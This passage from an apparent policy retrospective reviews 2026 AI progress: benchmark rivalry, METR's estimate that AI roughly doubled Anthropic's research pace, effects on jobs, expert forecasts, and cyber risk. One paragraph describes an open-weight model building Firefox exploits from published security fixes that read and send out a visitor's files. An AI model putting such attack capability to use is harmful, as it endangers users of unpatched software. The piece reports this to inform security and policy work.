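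Companies have also kept overtaking one another. After its release in September, GPT-6 Astra took the lead on Epoch's index. Opus 5.5 caught up in October, and Fable 5.2 passed both in November. On November 26, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark. The benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance.

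Kan and colleagues also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, which supports Sacks's point about specialization. Lee had found the same pattern in the earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, which scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But these differences are small. Sacks had contrasted specialization with one model becoming "all-knowing," but several models have become good at nearly everything.

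All these comparisons use models the public can test, so a company could be further ahead with a model it keeps for its own use.

### Has a takeoff begun?

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

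METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

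Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used a simple model to show why. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates add up:

total growth = growth from algorithms + growth from compute.

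If the total doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

2 + (growth from compute ÷ old growth from algorithms).

That factor is 3 if the two had been growing equally fast, and 2.5 if compute had been growing half as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of each, so tripling the pace without more experiments takes nine times the labor. Allowing for the uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra estimated the speed-up in labor at four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten, because each discovery makes the next harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve.

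Better AI could then speed up research further and produce still better AI. Cotra noted that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculated that progress was several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for AI-driven research. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

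There are good reasons not to extrapolate that far. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. The figure for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning about causes. Faster progress on well-specified tasks may not extend to choosing which research is worth doing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gave the early answer "No." *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measurements are getting less reliable as models improve.

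Sacks was right that no takeoff was under way in August 2025, but his argument that companies could not keep overtaking one another once one of them had achieved a takeoff now looks weaker. In 2026 AI was speeding up research at Anthropic while OpenAI and Google stayed close, so that kind of competition can continue at least through the early stages of self-improvement. If all three companies speed up together, Sacks's "Goldilocks" balance could survive, but he might turn out to be wrong that AGI was overhyped.

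### Jobs

Vance's claim that AI will "never" replace human beings has no end date, so events can contradict it but cannot confirm it. If the claim covers individual tasks, Epoch's use of AI for part of its chart-making is enough to contradict it, though few people would call that replacing a human being. The more important issue is whether companies will need fewer workers.

Anthropic has studied its own workforce, which is useful because few companies use AI more heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per employee rose as people adopted the tools, with more code per person and more sales per representative. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to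 read everything their agents wrote.

This partly supports Vance, who had argued that better tools make workers more productive. Anthropic's employees were directing and checking AI instead of losing their jobs to it. But the company was also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its managers had begun to value judgment more and technical expertise less. At a growing company, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires. Still, the effect on a recent graduate looking for a first programming job could be much the same as being replaced by AI.

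The Remote Labor Index shows that AI could now replace freelancers on many projects, but it doesn't measure how many clients have switched. Clients may not trust an agent that fails more than half the time, or may want someone who will answer for mistakes. Hong and colleagues noted that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They thought this might change task by task, because work at 65 percent of the required quality saves little if a person has to find and fix every mistake, while acceptable work lets the person hand over the task completely. Jobs could therefore look safe until shortly before AI can do them.

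### Cyberattacks and weapons

The Action Plan's cyber warning came true within a year, when Mythos helped prompt Trump's order on testing. By November 2026, the danger no longer depended on access to a restricted model like Mythos. Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six of the most recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The attacks used webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not do the same to Chrome, but thought better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

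Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skills. A government that restricts a dangerous closed model may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a similar one. That is a reason to repair software quickly and an argument against the Action Plan's uncritical support for open weights.

More capable models have not yet caused an obvious increase in damage. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, Stewart (2026) cited data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Fable 5. Defenders may have benefited from the models as much as attackers, or criminals may be slow to change their methods. The White House's forecast of a risk could still be right, since a risk can exist before it causes much harm.

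The warning about weapons of mass destruction is harder to assess. Researchers can let a model attack a browser on an isolated computer, but they cannot safely test whether it would help a novice release a virus. Such attacks are rare, so the absence of one is little evidence about the risk, and CAISI has published almost nothing about what American models can do in this area.

### What experts expected

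Experts have mostly forecast slower progress than the leaders of AI companies have. In November 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely with one another, which accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

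The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same panel again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, along with superforecasters (people with unusually accurate prediction records) and members of the public. The table gives the median answers. The length of a software task is the time it takes a human expert, and the tasks counted are those that AI completes with 80 percent success.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
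|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI handle eight-hour software tasks? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| How long a task will it handle by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists, if they do before 2100? | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |

The year 2050 in the last row uses the institute's very strict definition of AGI and assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. On that assumption, the experts also gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives overall chances of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Someone who thinks AGI only needs to match most experts at most computer tasks could accept all these numbers and still expect it in 2027.

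The experts were too cautious on at least one question. When the survey opened, the record for software tasks was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos, close to what the experts had expected by the end of the year. The survey also came before METR's report on Anthropic and the sharp rise in the Remote Labor Index. Progress in 2026 exceeded even the forecasts of people who took near-term AGI seriously. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

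### Was it reasonable to plan on near-term AGI in 2025?

Officials in 2025 should be judged by what they could have known then, so AI's progress in 2026 does not show that they should have counted on it.

The evidence then was mixed, and an official would have been overconfident to be certain either that AGI would arrive by 2028 or that it would not. The best agent failed 97.5 percent of the freelance projects, and most experts doubted the companies' timelines. In August 2025 METR (2025) published a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters about what would happen if AI sped up AI research, and noted significant disagreement over how to interpret even the existing measurements.

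Planning doesn't require certainty, though. Preparing is worthwhile if

probability of the event × harm that preparation would prevent > cost of preparation.

At a probability of 10 percent, preparation is worthwhile only if it would prevent harm worth more than ten times its cost. CAISI's testing and the duty to report large training runs easily meet that standard, because they cost little and early warning of a dangerous model could be worth billions. Giving up chip sales to much of the world costs far more, so to justify it Biden's officials needed either a higher probability or other good reasons, such as China's military use of the chips.

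By this standard, Sullivan's assumption that transformative AI was "distinctly possible" was reasonable whatever happened next. Buchanan's "quite likely" went further than most experts would have, but his forecast has been more accurate than theirs so far. Sacks described the models of 2025 fairly and admitted that things could change. His post was therefore a reasonable argument against expecting a single winner, but a weak one against preparing for AGI. Krishnan had much less reason to treat one disappointing release as proof.

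Vance's promise about jobs was the riskiest to plan on, since many workers would suffer if it proved wrong and the government had not prepared. The scenario planning that the Action Plan requested from the Labor Department would have been cheap enough to justify even for an official who saw only a one-in-twenty chance of mass job losses.
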